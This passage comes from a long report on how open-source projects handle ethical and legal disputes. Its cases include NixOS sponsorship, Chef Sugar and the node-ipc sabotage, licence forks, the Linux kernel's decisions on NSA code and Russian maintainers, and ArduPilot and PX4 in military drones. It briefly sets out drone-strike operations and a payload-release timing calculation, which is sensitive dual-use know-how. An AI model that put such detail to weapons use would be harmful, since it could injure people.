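The crisis may have put people off, but no project can grow by 15% every six months for long, so growth might have slowed anyway. The jump in late 2026 is also hard to interpret, and AI coding tools may account for some of it. The 24 people who left by April 2024 were about 1% of the contributors to that spring's release, too few to show up in totals like these. The totals also count a newcomer who fixes one typo the same as a reviewer with ten years' experience.

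heise online's *Dispute in the Nix community* predicted that some maintainers would certainly leave and make room for new ones. This came true for people who write and merge code, but much less so for people who run things. The Nixpkgs core team brought in 19 new committers (people who can merge changes) in the ten months before it disbanded, but could not find enough new members of its own.

### Chef Sugar and node-ipc

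A developer who controls a package can also remove it. Seth Vargo, a former Chef employee, wrote Chef Sugar, a set of helpers that made the company's server-configuration software easier to use. In September 2019, two days after news spread of Chef's contract with the immigration agency ICE, Vargo took Chef Sugar off GitHub and RubyGems, the site where Ruby programmers download packages. Chef's own products depended on it, and some customers' systems failed.

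Chef soon republished the code, which the company was entitled to do because Vargo had released it under the Apache licence. Its chief executive, Barry Crist, at first defended the contract and argued that Chef shouldn't pick and choose between US government agencies. Four days after the removal, he announced that Chef would not renew its contracts with ICE and the border protection agency when they expired over the following year. The company would also give charities a sum equal to its 2019 revenue from the two contracts.

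The removal failed as a technical measure within hours or days. ICE kept the software until its contract ran out, and could go on using Chef's open-source code after that. But the outage forced Chef's customers to pay attention to the contract, which was worth about $95,000. It is unclear how much Vargo contributed to the reversal, because activists were also attacking the company online that week and Crist attributed the decision to discussion inside Chef.

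In 2016 a developer in a dispute over a name withdrew left-pad, an eleven-line package, from npm, the main site for JavaScript packages. The withdrawal broke software all over the world. Npm restored the package and later stopped letting authors freely remove packages that others depend on, so few developers could do the same there today.

Node-ipc is a JavaScript package that lets programs on the same computer exchange messages. In March 2022, shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, its maintainer, Brandon Nozaki Miller, published versions that checked the computer's location and, if it was in Russia or Belarus, overwrote its files with a heart symbol. Miller soon removed the destructive code, and later versions instead put a text file with a message of peace on people's desktops. Many developers who had never heard of node-ipc received it because the tools for Vue.js, a popular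 framework for building websites, installed it automatically.

Vargo stopped offering his software, but existing copies still worked. Miller exploited people's trust in updates to destroy their files based on their location, so a hospital in Minsk or a Russian opponent of the war was as much a target as a ministry. There is no sign that the sabotage affected the Russian army. Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, told customers to temporarily stop updating their software, which also meant going without security fixes. Miller had a good cause, but he gave companies a reason to distrust every other maintainer. The Open Source Initiative condemned the sabotage and wrote that the damage to open source far outweighed any possible benefit.

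### When has leaving changed a decision?

Most of the good evidence on forks comes from commercial disputes. Foster studied three companies that moved popular projects to licences that are not open source, mainly to stop rivals from profiting from their work. In each case other companies started a fork, and Foster counted who wrote the code before and after. Foster deliberately chose successful forks. About 18 projects had made such a licence change since 2018, and Foster found sustained forks of only five.

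Redis, a database, is the closest case to a walkout. In the year before the company dropped its open-source licence, twelve regular contributors from outside the company wrote 54% of the commits, and six employees wrote 28%. In the six months afterwards, none of the twelve made more than a few commits. Many went to a fork called Valkey, where 18 of the 29 regular contributors had previously worked on Redis. Redis employees made up part of the loss by writing almost as many commits in those six months as in the whole previous year, but the overall rate of commits still fell by roughly 30%. The company did not offer an open-source licence again until May 2025, more than a year after the change.

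At Elastic, which makes a search engine, employees had always written over 95% of the code, so there were few outside contributors to leave. Amazon forked the software, and Elastic added an open-source licence again after three and a half years. HashiCorp also wrote nearly all of its own Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. It had not restored the open-source licence a year later, although over 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed a manifesto asking it to. Only 31 people, from 11 organisations, made five or more commits to the resulting fork, OpenTofu, in its first year, and one company wrote over half of the code. We cannot tell from Foster's figures whether the forks caused the two reversals.

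The forks that did well had companies paying people to work on them because their own products relied on the software. Forking a project over weapons is harder because companies lack that incentive. A company that sells database hosting loses money if it can't use the database, but not when a conference takes $5,000 from Anduril. A fork can also replace the original if it has broad support. In 2004 developers forked XFree86, the software that drew windows on most Linux desktops, after a licence change. The companies and developers who relied on it backed the fork, and the original project died.

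*Forking Around* (Dhasmana, Roy and colleagues, 2021) compared eight measures of how projects operate with the projects' outcomes, using data from the Apache Software Foundation's incubator for new projects. Hard forks were one of three factors associated with success. But this is a correlation among young projects, and it provides little evidence about splits over values.

NixOS contributors had more leverage than any of these companies' outside developers, because volunteers released the system and ran its servers. Some of them went on strike in April 2024, which soon led to a sponsorship policy, and Dolstra left the board nine days after the letter that threatened a fork. Lix went public only after he left, and Auxolotl had nothing to run, so the LWN reader who called Auxolotl credible was not quite right that Dolstra's departure came after credible forks. The board gave way to the threat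 of a fork, along with a strike, two dozen resignations and over 100 signatures.

It also helped that the strikers and signatories asked for a vote on sponsors and a change of chair, both of which the board could grant. Chef could likewise decline to renew a contract. But Wohlschlager complained that better packages help weapons makers, which no board, committee or fork can prevent while the software is open source.

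## Do projects accept code from intelligence agencies and sanctioned companies?

Maintainers of open-source software decide whose code goes into the official copy, though they cannot choose who uses it. The Linux kernel has included code from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications, since 2003. But in October 2024, the kernel project removed about a dozen Russian developers from its list of maintainers, mainly because of US sanctions law.

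### How a patch gets into Linux

Developers send Linux kernel patches by email to public mailing lists, where anyone can read and criticise them. They can find the people responsible for each part of the kernel in a file called MAINTAINERS. Each sender adds a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds their own "Signed-off-by" line and passes it on, usually to Linus Torvalds, who started Linux and makes the final decision on each release. Senders do not have to name their employer.

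Some developers think reviewers should judge only the code, because everyone can inspect a patch and change it later. Others think reviewers should also judge the contributor, since no review catches everything. In 2024 somebody using the name Jia Tan hid a back door in xz, a widely used compression tool, after winning its maintainer's trust with about two years of useful work. Maintainers may also turn down good code because they do not want to help the company that sent it. That was the concern with the Russian contributions, while the NSA's raised the fear of hidden flaws.

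### SELinux and Speck

The NSA released SELinux in December 2000. Normally, a Linux program can open any file that the user running it can open. SELinux lets an administrator write a policy that limits each program to the files and network connections it needs, so an attacker who takes over a web server cannot also read the mail on the same machine. Torvalds did not merge the first version because he wanted a general interface that would work with any security system. Developers from several organisations built one, and SELinux joined the official kernel through it in 2003. Android phones now use SELinux.

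Speck is a cipher, a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. The NSA published it and a sister cipher, Simon, in 2013 for small, cheap devices. Google wanted Speck for low-cost Android phones whose chips had no built-in support for AES, the standard cipher. Google developer Eric Biggers wrote the code, which entered Linux in version 4.17 in June 2018, mainly because of Google's backing, according to Tom's Hardware's *NSA-Designed Speck Algorithm to Be Removed From Linux 4.20*.

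Programmers can check that code implements a cipher correctly, but reading the code does not tell them whether the NSA knows how to break the cipher. The NSA had previously designed a random number generator with a back door, Dual EC, as Ashur and Luykx recall in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had made Dual EC a standard in 2005.

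The NSA also published Speck without the design explanation that cipher designers normally provide. It released one in 2017, but experts on the ISO committee considering the two ciphers found that the part on security mostly cited other people's research. They were particularly worried about the number of rounds. Speck repeats a simple scrambling step many times, and each repetition, or round, makes it harder to attack. The security margin is the share of rounds that the best known attack cannot reach. The NSA claimed a margin of more than 25% for every version of both ciphers. Using the agency's own figures, the experts calculated that the highest margin for any version of Speck was 18.2%, because known methods would reach 18 of that version's 22 rounds. This margin is thin, but nobody in the dispute showed how to break the full cipher.

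ISO's members are national standards bodies, which vote on proposals and try to reach consensus. Of the four that answered the first call for views on Simon and Speck, the United States and Russia were in favour, and Germany and Norway were against. Menn (2017) reported in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and elsewhere suspected the NSA of promoting the ciphers because it could break them. The agency gave up all but the strongest versions, but ISO rejected those too in April 2018. That November, however, ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

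Soon after the April vote, the security developer Jason Donenfeld proposed removing Speck from Linux. Donenfeld (2018) argued that it was best not to ship a cipher that ISO had rejected, "before anyone actually starts using it by accident". Linux 4.17 still included Speck when it came out in June. In August Google decided that Android would not use Speck after all. Donenfeld proposed the removal again, Biggers approved the patch, and the maintainer of the kernel's cryptography code accepted it on 4 September.

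Google's change of plan mattered because kernel developers have little reason to maintain code that nobody uses. In his message with the final patch, Donenfeld called the code "unused, undesired" and noted that its original authors had changed their minds. He did not mention the ISO vote or any weakness in the cipher.

Biggers wanted to stop speculation that Google's cryptographers had found a back door. Ts'o (2018), a veteran kernel developer, replied that the arguments over Speck were "purely political". The doubts about its security margin were technical, but he was right that the change that summer was political, because Google had not announced a new attack. According to LWN's *Adiantum* (2019), Google dropped Speck because of opposition to its NSA origins and developed a replacement, which Linux merged for version 5.0.

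Linux therefore kept code that the NSA had written and removed code that Google had written. This makes more sense if maintainers were judging how much outsiders could check rather than who sent the code. Anyone can read SELinux's code and policies, and it mostly adds restrictions to Linux's ordinary ones, so users do not need to trust the NSA very much. Speck's users had to trust that the agency was not keeping an attack secret.

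### Declining patches from Baikal

Baikal Electronics is a Russian chip designer, founded in 2012 to supply state-owned companies with an alternative to Intel and AMD. In March 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Baikal developer Serge Semin sent the Linux kernel project 13 fixes for a network driver used by chips from several manufacturers. Two reviewers began commenting on the details. Less than 19 hours after Semin's email, Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the kernel's networking code, wrote that the maintainers "don't feel comfortable accepting patches" from Semin's organisation or relating to its hardware (Kicinski, 2023). He asked Semin to withhold networking contributions until further notice.

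Kicinski did not mention the war or sanctions, and he did not criticize the code. Judging by their titles, at least two of the fixes concerned chips from other manufacturers, so the refusal also affected people with no connection to Baikal.

Ryabitsev-Prime made a fuller case for refusing in a personal post that was explicitly not a Linux Foundation statement, describing Baikal as a company with practically one customer, the Russian state, including its army. A company whose driver gets into the official kernel receives free reviews and automated testing, and other developers keep the driver working for years. Companies that sell hardware pool the money for this because they all benefit. In Baikal's case, they would have been paying to support a sanctioned supplier of the Russian military.

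This complicates the distinction between sponsorship and patches in the NixOS dispute, where opponents of Anduril's advertising did not ask the project to refuse patches from the company's engineers. Unlike a bug fix in shared code, a driver for a company's own chip mostly helps that company, and people outside the company do part of the work. Ryabitsev-Prime's argument therefore supports refusing Baikal's drivers much better than it supports refusing general fixes. Kicinski refused both.

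### The maintainers removed in 2024

On 18 October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the Linux kernel's most senior maintainers, posted a patch that deleted some entries from the MAINTAINERS file "due to various compliance requirements". The developers could return if they provided "sufficient documentation". Within three days the patch was in a test version of Linux. Uytterhoeven (2024), another maintainer, called the wording "very vague", asked for the rules and worried that the patch would allow abuse. WangYuli (2024), a developer at the Chinese company UnionTech, wrote that the removed maintainers should at least have been notified.

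Two days later Torvalds (2024) confirmed that sanctions against Russia were the reason for the removals and said they would not be reversed. He blamed much of the protest on "Russian troll factories" and said that, as a Finn, he was not going to support Russian aggression. Because he gave both a legal and a moral reason, it was harder to tell whether the removals went further than the law required.

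Semin, one of those removed, complained in a farewell message that a senior maintainer would not tell him what the requirements were. The kernel developer Bottomley (2024) apologised and summarised the legal advice, which was that nobody could be in the MAINTAINERS file if their employer was on the main US sanctions list or was owned by a company on it. Semin's employer was on the list. "Documentation" meant proof that an employer was not on the list. Bottomley hoped that the removals would satisfy the US Treasury and that the kernel would not also have to remove existing patches. When someone asked in what capacity he was speaking, he replied that he had "no official capacity at all".

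heise online's *Dismissed Linux maintainers* concluded that the developers worked for sanctioned companies, and that accusations of a general suspicion against Russians were off the table. That seems too generous. kirr (2024), a reader of LWN, searched the file before and after the patch and found that every address ending in .ru had gone. Ten developers had such addresses. Three of them used Mail.ru, an email service so common in Russia that another reader compared it to a German having an account with GMX. Semin, who used Gmail, was the only person removed without a .ru address. One of the ten, Abylay Ospan, was back in the file about two weeks later. It looks as though somebody first removed everyone with a Russian address and then left them to show that their employers were not on the list.

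### What US sanctions forbid

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) runs the sanctions programmes. Its list of Specially Designated Nationals names people and organisations that Americans generally may not do business with. The ban also covers any company in which listed parties own at least half, directly or indirectly. For example, if a listed bank owns half of a holding company that owns half of a software firm, the ban covers the firm even though it is not on the list. Some programmes cover a whole country or region, such as Iran or Crimea. A developer who breaks the rules unknowingly can still be liable.

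In January 2025, more than three months after the removals, the Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* gave guidance on how these rules apply to software projects. US export controls generally do not apply to published code, but sanctions have no blanket exemption for it. Most sanctions programmes exempt "informational materials", which appear to include source code. The foundation's lawyers think that Americans can therefore receive code from a listed company but may not provide the company with a service, which could include helping its developers improve a patch.

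| What a US maintainer might do with a developer at a listed company | The Linux Foundation's reading |
|---|---|
| Merge an unsolicited patch that fixes a general bug | Generally lawful |
| Improve the patch without the sender's help, then merge it | Should be lawful |
| Discuss with the sender how to improve it | Probably unlawful |
| Ask the sender to write or change code | Outside the exemption |
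| Merge a driver for the listed company's own chip | Probably unlawful |
| Sign a contributor licence agreement, a contract about rights in the code | Unlawful |

Submitting the same driver through a third party or from a private email account does not make it lawful. On this reading, a developer at Baikal could still send a bug fix but could hardly be a maintainer, because maintainers spend much of their time discussing patches.

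In *Linux banned Russian contributors*, written for the Software Freedom Conservancy, Sanders (2024) called the removals defensible but unnecessary. Many people attributed them to a presidential order that the government had extended to software services a month earlier. Sanders pointed out that the order prevents Americans from providing services to Russians, whereas a Russian who sends a patch is providing something to Americans. He concluded that no sanction on Russia stops Russians from contributing to American projects under the GPL. He also doubted that rejecting good code weakened Russia's war effort.

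The foundation and Sanders disagree mainly about whether reviewing a patch is a service to its sender. The free labour that Ryabitsev-Prime described suggests it can be, at least for a chip maker's drivers. The foundation acknowledges that OFAC has not issued clear guidance, so either side could be wrong. The foundation can afford lawyers to work through the lists and still chose caution. Smaller projects usually have nobody to do this, and Sanders expected that many could not manage even the checks that Linux made.

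### What happened to the Baikal code

Semin had written most of the kernel's support for Baikal chips, and nobody took over after Linux removed him as a maintainer. In February 2026 Andy Shevchenko proposed deleting 720 lines of that code because the work would never be finished, and Dunlap (2026) approved the patch. Torvalds merged a first batch of deletions for Linux 7.1 on 15 April, according to It's FOSS's *Russian Baikal CPUs Are Losing Their Place in the Linux Kernel*. The developers gave a technical reason for the deletions, as they had with Speck, but the code was unmaintained partly because of Semin's removal.

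Baikal's customers can keep using version 6.18 or earlier, or maintain the code themselves. Alexey Smirnov, chairman of the Russian software company Basalt SPO, told www1.ru that Russian companies could build their own versions of the kernel if necessary (*Linux Disables Support for "Baikal T-1" Chips*, 2026). Basalt was already doing this for another Baikal chip. In February, Gnusarev (2026), one of its developers, posted patches for the company's own version of Linux and marked one "Do-not-upstream", meaning nobody should send it to the official kernel.

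The refusals therefore did not stop Russian companies from running Linux on Baikal chips, but they moved the work of maintenance to Russia. Their effect was probably small compared with the other sanctions. According to It's FOSS, Baikal lost access to its Taiwanese manufacturer in 2022, and 150,000 finished processors were stuck in Taiwan. The company had shipped only 85,000 processors in total by the end of 2024.

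### RISC-V moves to Switzerland

A project can try to avoid such decisions by moving its foundation to another country. RISC-V is an open instruction set, a set of basic commands that a processor understands, and any company may use it in its chips. It came out of Pentagon-supported research at the University of California, Berkeley. Its foundation was in Delaware, and the members included the Chinese companies Huawei and Alibaba. In November 2019 the foundation's chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that it would move to Switzerland because foreign members worried about US trade restrictions, although none had yet affected its work. Fierce Sensors' *RISC-V moves to neutral Switzerland over trade disruption* quotes the foundation as saying that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions". Some US lawmakers suspected that the move was meant to keep the Chinese members.

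The move may have reassured people. *Sustaining Standards Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that RISC-V's membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025. Interest in RISC-V was growing anyway, so the move cannot explain all of the growth.

The move to Switzerland did not end the pressure from Washington. In 2023, 18 members of Congress from both parties urged the government to restrict Americans from working with RISC-V, to keep China from dominating processor technology. Such a rule would apply to American engineers and companies wherever the foundation was based. *Regarding Proposed US Restrictions on RISC-V*, a blog post by a participant in the project, objected that the restrictions would mainly reduce American involvement and strengthen Arm, the dominant seller of competing designs. CSIS was still arguing against American withdrawal two years later.

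Relocation would help Linux even less. Bottomley noted that most of its infrastructure and many of its maintainers are in the United States, and Torvalds pointed out that the sanctions were "not just a US thing". The Linux Foundation lists Switzerland itself among countries with their own sanctions programmes.

### Does law make projects act faster?

The October removals, which were decided by law, were quick and barely explained, while the argument over NixOS's sponsors, which was about ethics, was open and lasted eight months. Kicinski's refusal of Baikal's patches may not fit this pattern. He refused them within a day, in two sentences, and said only that the maintainers were uncomfortable. He may have had sanctions in mind, but if his objection was moral, this was the quickest and least explained of all these decisions.

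geert (2024), commenting on LWN that December, understood that organisers had also presented the reasons for the removals to maintainers at an invitation-only meeting in Vienna in September, so the decision took at least a month and the public saw only the last few days of it. ISO's experts were slow too, but much of their argument took place in meetings and private emails. The RISC-V foundation, by contrast, moved because of laws that might be passed and explained its reasons in advance. It could do so because no restriction applied to it yet.

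How many people have to agree seems to matter more than whether the reason is legal or moral. Kicinski could turn away a contributor on behalf of a few colleagues, and Kroah-Hartman needed only Torvalds to accept the patch. NixOS's organisers, board, moderators and marketing team had to negotiate, as did ISO's national bodies.

The foundation's guidance shows that a project can publish the rules without discussing anyone's case, even though legal advice makes people more reluctant to explain themselves. If the guidance had come out before the patch, Semin and the others would have known why they were losing their positions and what documents they needed to get them back.

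## What can a project do when its software is used in weapons?

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked four Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into Russia in lorries. The drones ran ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot that began as a hobby project. Its developers had pledged in 2018 not to help anyone build weapons with it, but the Ukrainians could download it like anybody else. Developers who object to their software's use in weapons can control only their own actions.

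### What an autopilot does

An autopilot keeps a drone stable and on course. It runs on a small circuit board, reads motion sensors and satellite positions, and adjusts the motors many times a second. It can also fly a route between points on a map, or return home if the radio link fails. ArduPilot's volunteer and paid developers have extended the software to helicopters, aeroplanes, ground vehicles and submarines. Its main open-source rival is PX4. Betaflight, which hobbyists wrote for racing drones, is simpler, and both Russian and Ukrainian forces use it to fly attack drones.

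Writing and testing a reliable autopilot is expensive. A missile maker can include that cost in the price of a million-dollar weapon, while a group that assembles drones for a few hundred dollars each can start from ArduPilot, which is free, runs on cheap hardware and has had years of testing by hobbyists.

According to CSIS's *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, ArduPilot kept the drones in the June attack from crashing when commands were delayed. Operators outside Russia steered them over Russian mobile phone networks, using a webcam, a modem and a small computer such as a Raspberry Pi on each drone. Commands sent that way arrive late and sometimes not at all. ArduPilot held each drone's heading and altitude until the next command came.

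The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each, so the 117 that Ukraine launched cost at most $117,000, not counting the explosives or the 18 months of planning. Ukraine said they hit more than 40 aircraft. US officials estimated that they hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10 of those, according to Reuters' *Ukraine damaged fewer Russian warplanes in drone attack than claimed*.

### The pledge that ArduPilot's developers made

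Some years before the strike, the development team voted to stay out of weapons work. The rules are in the developer code of conduct, which the project adopted on 2 January 2018 (ArduPilot, 2018). Anyone who joins the team pledges to "Not knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot". The code's examples of unacceptable behaviour by contributors mostly concern harassment and insults, but they also include "Modifying ArduPilot code to intentionally support weaponization" and "Knowingly designing, testing or using weaponized systems running ArduPilot". Developers must also try to understand the intent of any work that they have reason to think could involve a weapon.

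The weapons rule in ArduPilot's code of conduct applies everywhere, while most of the code's other rules apply only in the project's own spaces or when somebody represents the project in public. A team member who arms ArduPilot drones in a weekend job breaks the rule even if they never mention the job on the forum. Maintainers can ban the person or reject their contributions.

ArduPilot's code of conduct does not bind people who only use the software. They accept its licence, which has no weapons clause. The Ukrainian security service therefore broke no rule by using the software. Developers who had improved how ArduPilot copes with a poor connection broke no rule either, because the code covers only deliberate help with weapons, and the same improvement helps rescue teams flying over mountains.

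The hard cases are features that have both civilian and obvious military uses. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum from before the strike, one participant said they had "always cringed a bit" at the software's support for dropping bags of flour or fruit, because the same calculation can aim a bomb. A drone flying at 10 metres per second and a height of 50 metres must release flour, a first-aid kit or a grenade about 32 metres before the target, because each takes about 3.2 seconds to fall (ignoring air resistance). A developer in the thread conceded that the border between search-and-rescue equipment and weapons can be "tight".

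ArduPilot has since extended its rule to AI coding assistants. A file in its code repository instructs them to "Never generate code that supports weaponization" and to refuse to help prepare contributions that violate the code of conduct. Many coding assistants read such files before they start work. The instruction may stop a careless contributor, but a drone maker working on its own copy of the code can delete the file.

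### The argument from self-defence

The founders of ArduPilot reacted to the strike mostly with astonishment. Chris Anderson, who started the project, wrote "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy", as 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reported. ITC.ua's *The drones that destroyed the Russian planes were controlled by ArduPilot software* described the software's creators as delighted, though that may be the Ukrainian outlet's own feeling. Jason Short, another founder, wrote that he would not have predicted it in a million years and "just wanted to make flying robots". Neither condemned the attack in those posts.

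ArduPilot forum members had been arguing about the war for some time. In the thread *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?*, somebody asked whether anyone was testing the software against electronic warfare, such as jamming, in Ukraine. The first person to reply warned that weapons were a divisive subject and contrary to the developers' code of conduct. The questioner answered that the Russians would hardly struggle with the moral dilemma. Someone then replied on behalf of the project that it took no part in any war and would not discuss military matters.

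The remark about the Russians has some merit. A refusal to help anyone applies to both armies, but it does more harm to the one that relies on volunteers and software written by others. In the earlier thread, a participant cited the R18, a Ukrainian bomber drone that runs ArduPilot, as an example of the software being used to defend civilians, and wrote that people have a right to freedom and sovereignty. On this view, a developer who declines to help is not neutral, because the attack continues and the defenders are slightly worse equipped.

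The code makes no exception for self-defence. Read literally, it would require a Ukrainian team member to leave if they were drafted and flew armed ArduPilot drones. That seems harsh, and a project could avoid it by limiting its rule to work done on the project itself.

But an exception would force ArduPilot's team to take sides in each war, and its members would probably not agree. The project's contributors live in many countries, and the person who started the earlier thread was upset about armed drones in the Middle East, where people disagree bitterly about who is defending themselves. A flat refusal avoids those arguments and takes no time to apply.

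Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology in Britain, would leave the judgement to governments. Brock told Hamill (2025), in *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*, that Russia could equally use ArduPilot, and that the open-source community and its licences "make no judgement on who uses the software or what for". Brock compared restricting the software because of the attack to banning knives after a stabbing. This is a good argument against restricting ArduPilot by law, but Brock's description fits ArduPilot's licence and not its developers, who voted to make a judgement about weapons.

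### PX4 and the Dronecode Foundation

PX4's developers made the opposite choice. The project belongs to the Dronecode Foundation, a part of the Linux Foundation that also maintains MAVLink, the set of messages drones and ground stations use to communicate. Roche reports in *Community Update* that this ecosystem has more than 15,000 contributors and over a million drones, and that its licences are permissive. A company can therefore change PX4 and sell the result without publishing its changes. ArduPilot is under the GPL, so a company that sells drones running it must offer the source code to the buyer but need not offer it to the public.

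Lorenz Meier, who created PX4 and MAVLink, chairs the Dronecode Foundation and is chief executive of Auterion, which sells drone software. Auterion names the US, British, German and Ukrainian militaries as customers. *Covered in the leading world media outlets*, its collection of headlines, includes one about a contract to deliver 33,000 drone strike kits to Ukraine. DeltaQuad, a drone maker that cites its frontline experience since 2022, joined the Dronecode Foundation at the highest membership level.

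In May 2026 the Dronecode Foundation started a working group for MAVLink-Military, an extension of MAVLink for armed forces and similar users. Meier had written the first draft. The foundation's *Kicking Off the New MAVLink Military Working Group in Washington, D.C* lists targeting and engagement, and the arming of payloads (the equipment a drone carries), among the early subjects. The new messages use a reserved range of identification numbers, so existing civilian drones still work unchanged.

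The Dronecode Foundation's *MAVLink-M Work Group Announcement* (2026) gives a practical reason for a shared military standard. Companies were already adding their own private military messages to MAVLink, which would have split it into incompatible versions. With a shared standard, an army could buy an aircraft from one firm and a compatible payload from another. Widdows (2026), in *Dronecode Hackathon Demonstrates Cross-Vendor MAVLink-Military Integrations*, reported that teams from 14 companies, some of them direct competitors, got seven such combinations working at a two-day event that summer. One participant, the Finnish firm Artificer Group, explained its interest by saying that it helps to "guard and arm the eastern border of NATO". In October the foundation held a meeting in Amsterdam that it billed as a "Defense Edition", according to *Build, Launch, and Soar with Dronecode*.

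PX4's openness about its military ties avoids some of what went wrong at NixOS, where contributors discovered such ties from an advertisement three days before a conference. Contributors who dislike weapons can see PX4's ties before they join and go to ArduPilot instead.

But the foundation's "neutral" governance means neutrality between vendors. Meier wrote the draft, chairs the foundation that will ratify it, and runs Auterion, which sponsored the kickoff and hosted the summer event. Proposals must come with working implementations, which is sensible engineering but also favours companies that already make military drones. The foundation at first reserved seats in the group for its members, but later said others could join. None of this is hidden, and a bad standard would hurt Auterion too. Still, the founder whom NixOS contributors complained about had much weaker commercial interests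 in the decisions at stake.

Because MAVLink-Military is a public standard, any army can implement it, including Russia's, just as any army can use ArduPilot. The standard's supporters presumably expect allied countries with many small suppliers to gain more from it than an opponent would.

Armed forces may want to take part in open-source projects directly. *Lessons for the ADF from Operation Spider's Web* (Joyce, Vicino and colleagues, 2025), written by members of the Australian Defence Force, suggests that the force could engage with open-source communities and release code or designs that are not sensitive. An Australian military engineer who tests armed drones could take part openly in PX4, but could not join ArduPilot's development team if the drones ran ArduPilot.

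### What a refusal can affect

A project whose developers object to weapons can still withhold help in several ways. Each causes a weapons maker some trouble but is fairly easy to get around.

| What developers can refuse | What the weapons maker loses | How it can manage without |
|---|---|---|
| Support on the forum | Free advice from people who know the code | Hire engineers, or ask without mentioning weapons |
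| Public discussion of military uses | Tips from other users, and publicity | Talk in private groups |
| Features that serve weapons | Other people's reviews, testing and upkeep | Write the feature in its own copy |
| Sales of hardware | A ready-made part for every drone | Buy from a reseller or another manufacturer |
| Their own future work | Those developers' skills | Rely on whoever carries on |

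Support is the easiest thing for a project to refuse, but also the easiest for someone to get by disguising the purpose of a question. In one exchange, a person warned a questioner off the subject of jamming, then explained that the software is only as vulnerable to interference as the components around it, so good shielding should keep it working. The same advice would help anyone who flies near a radio mast. Refusing works better when a question has no civilian version, such as how to set off a charge on impact.

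A project can also close forum threads about using its software in weapons. One participant in the thread about military uses asked for it to be closed because people were "posting all the ways ardupilot can be used as a weapons platform". Locking the thread would have kept the project's own forum from becoming a list of such uses, though it would not have removed the software from any drone.

A project that declines to add a feature hurts small users most. A volunteer group near the front may not have a programmer who can add the missing function and keep it working with each new release, while a company such as Auterion does. AI coding tools are narrowing this gap by letting people with little training write code they would once have had to request.

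Hardware makers have more control than software projects because a buyer needs a board for every drone but can download the software once for all of them. Holybro, which makes flight controllers that run PX4, states in its *Code of Conduct* that it does not sell products intended for weapons, and it counts all military drones as weapons. A buyer would find it hard to pass off an order for 33,000 boards as hobby use, but much easier with a few hundred bought through resellers. Holybro also cannot stop a competitor from selling to the same customer.

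A company that makes general-purpose robots can also oppose their use as weapons. In 2022 Open Robotics, the organisation behind the Robot Operating System (ROS), joined Boston Dynamics, Unitree and other manufacturers in signing the open letter "General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized", which Robohub introduced in *General purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022). In *We need to talk about ROSM, RTK, WMI, GVSC, Weaponization*, a ROS forum member asked why a paintball gun on a privately owned robot dog was more offensive than contributing code to ROS-M, a military version of ROS, as some of the letter's supporters did. Developers can oppose guns on robots and still support building an army robots that clear mines or carry supplies, but they depend on the army not to arm those robots after delivery.

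The last option is for developers to stop working on the software. Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a widely used open-source system that finds and labels objects in images quickly enough to work on live video. In February 2020 he announced that he had given up computer-vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and the threat to privacy. His departure had no visible effect on other people's work. Two months later, other researchers released a fourth version of YOLO, and many more versions have followed.

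### What developers think they control

*Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source* (2022), by David Gray Widder, Nafus and colleagues, reports similar attitudes outside drone projects. Widder interviewed contributors to an open-source project for making deepfakes, videos in which software puts one person's face on another's body. The contributors felt they had little say over how the software was used, partly because of the licence and partly because they thought somebody would build the technology anyway. They felt more responsible for things close to them, such as the software's design and their community's standards.

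The study also distinguished between harm from how software is built and harm from how people use it. Openness helps with the first, because outsiders can inspect the code and report faults, but much less with the second, because people can run the software where nobody sees them. For example, anyone can check how ArduPilot holds a drone's altitude, but its developers learned of the June attack from videos, as the public did.

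A year later, Widder and other colleagues studied software engineers more generally in *It's about power*, using 115 survey responses and 21 interviews across five continents. Military use was among the engineers' concerns, along with privacy, advertising and surveillance. Many knew what troubled them but could do little about it, because they feared for their jobs or their employers had no reason to change course. The respondents were not a random sample, so the study cannot show how common these concerns are.

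Refusing to help with military uses seems easier for volunteers. An unpaid ArduPilot developer can ignore a question about jamming without losing anything, but an engineer whose employer sells strike kits may have to look for another job if they refuse.

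## Which open-weight models forbid military use, and who decides?

ArduPilot's developers work under the GPL, so their pledge on weapons covers only themselves. A company that trains an AI model doesn't need consent from outside contributors, so it can write whatever terms it likes. Meta, DeepSeek, the Allen Institute for AI and MiniMax have all forbidden military use of a model or dataset. DeepSeek and the Allen Institute later dropped their bans. Meta made exceptions for selected armies, and in 2026 it released a model with no ban. MiniMax, a Chinese company, dropped its ban, brought it back and still has it.

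### How use restrictions got into model licences

In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive or abusive writing. It kept the weights of its successor, GPT-3, private and let researchers use the model only through OpenAI's servers. Contractor and colleagues, who first circulated their licensing proposal in 2020, wanted an option between withholding a model and releasing it without conditions. Many companies had published ethical guidelines for AI, but nobody could enforce them, and legislators were slow. Contractor and colleagues argued that a licence would let developers set conditions that a court could enforce. They thought control mattered most for models that few others could afford to rebuild, such as GPT-3, which reportedly cost over $10 million to train.

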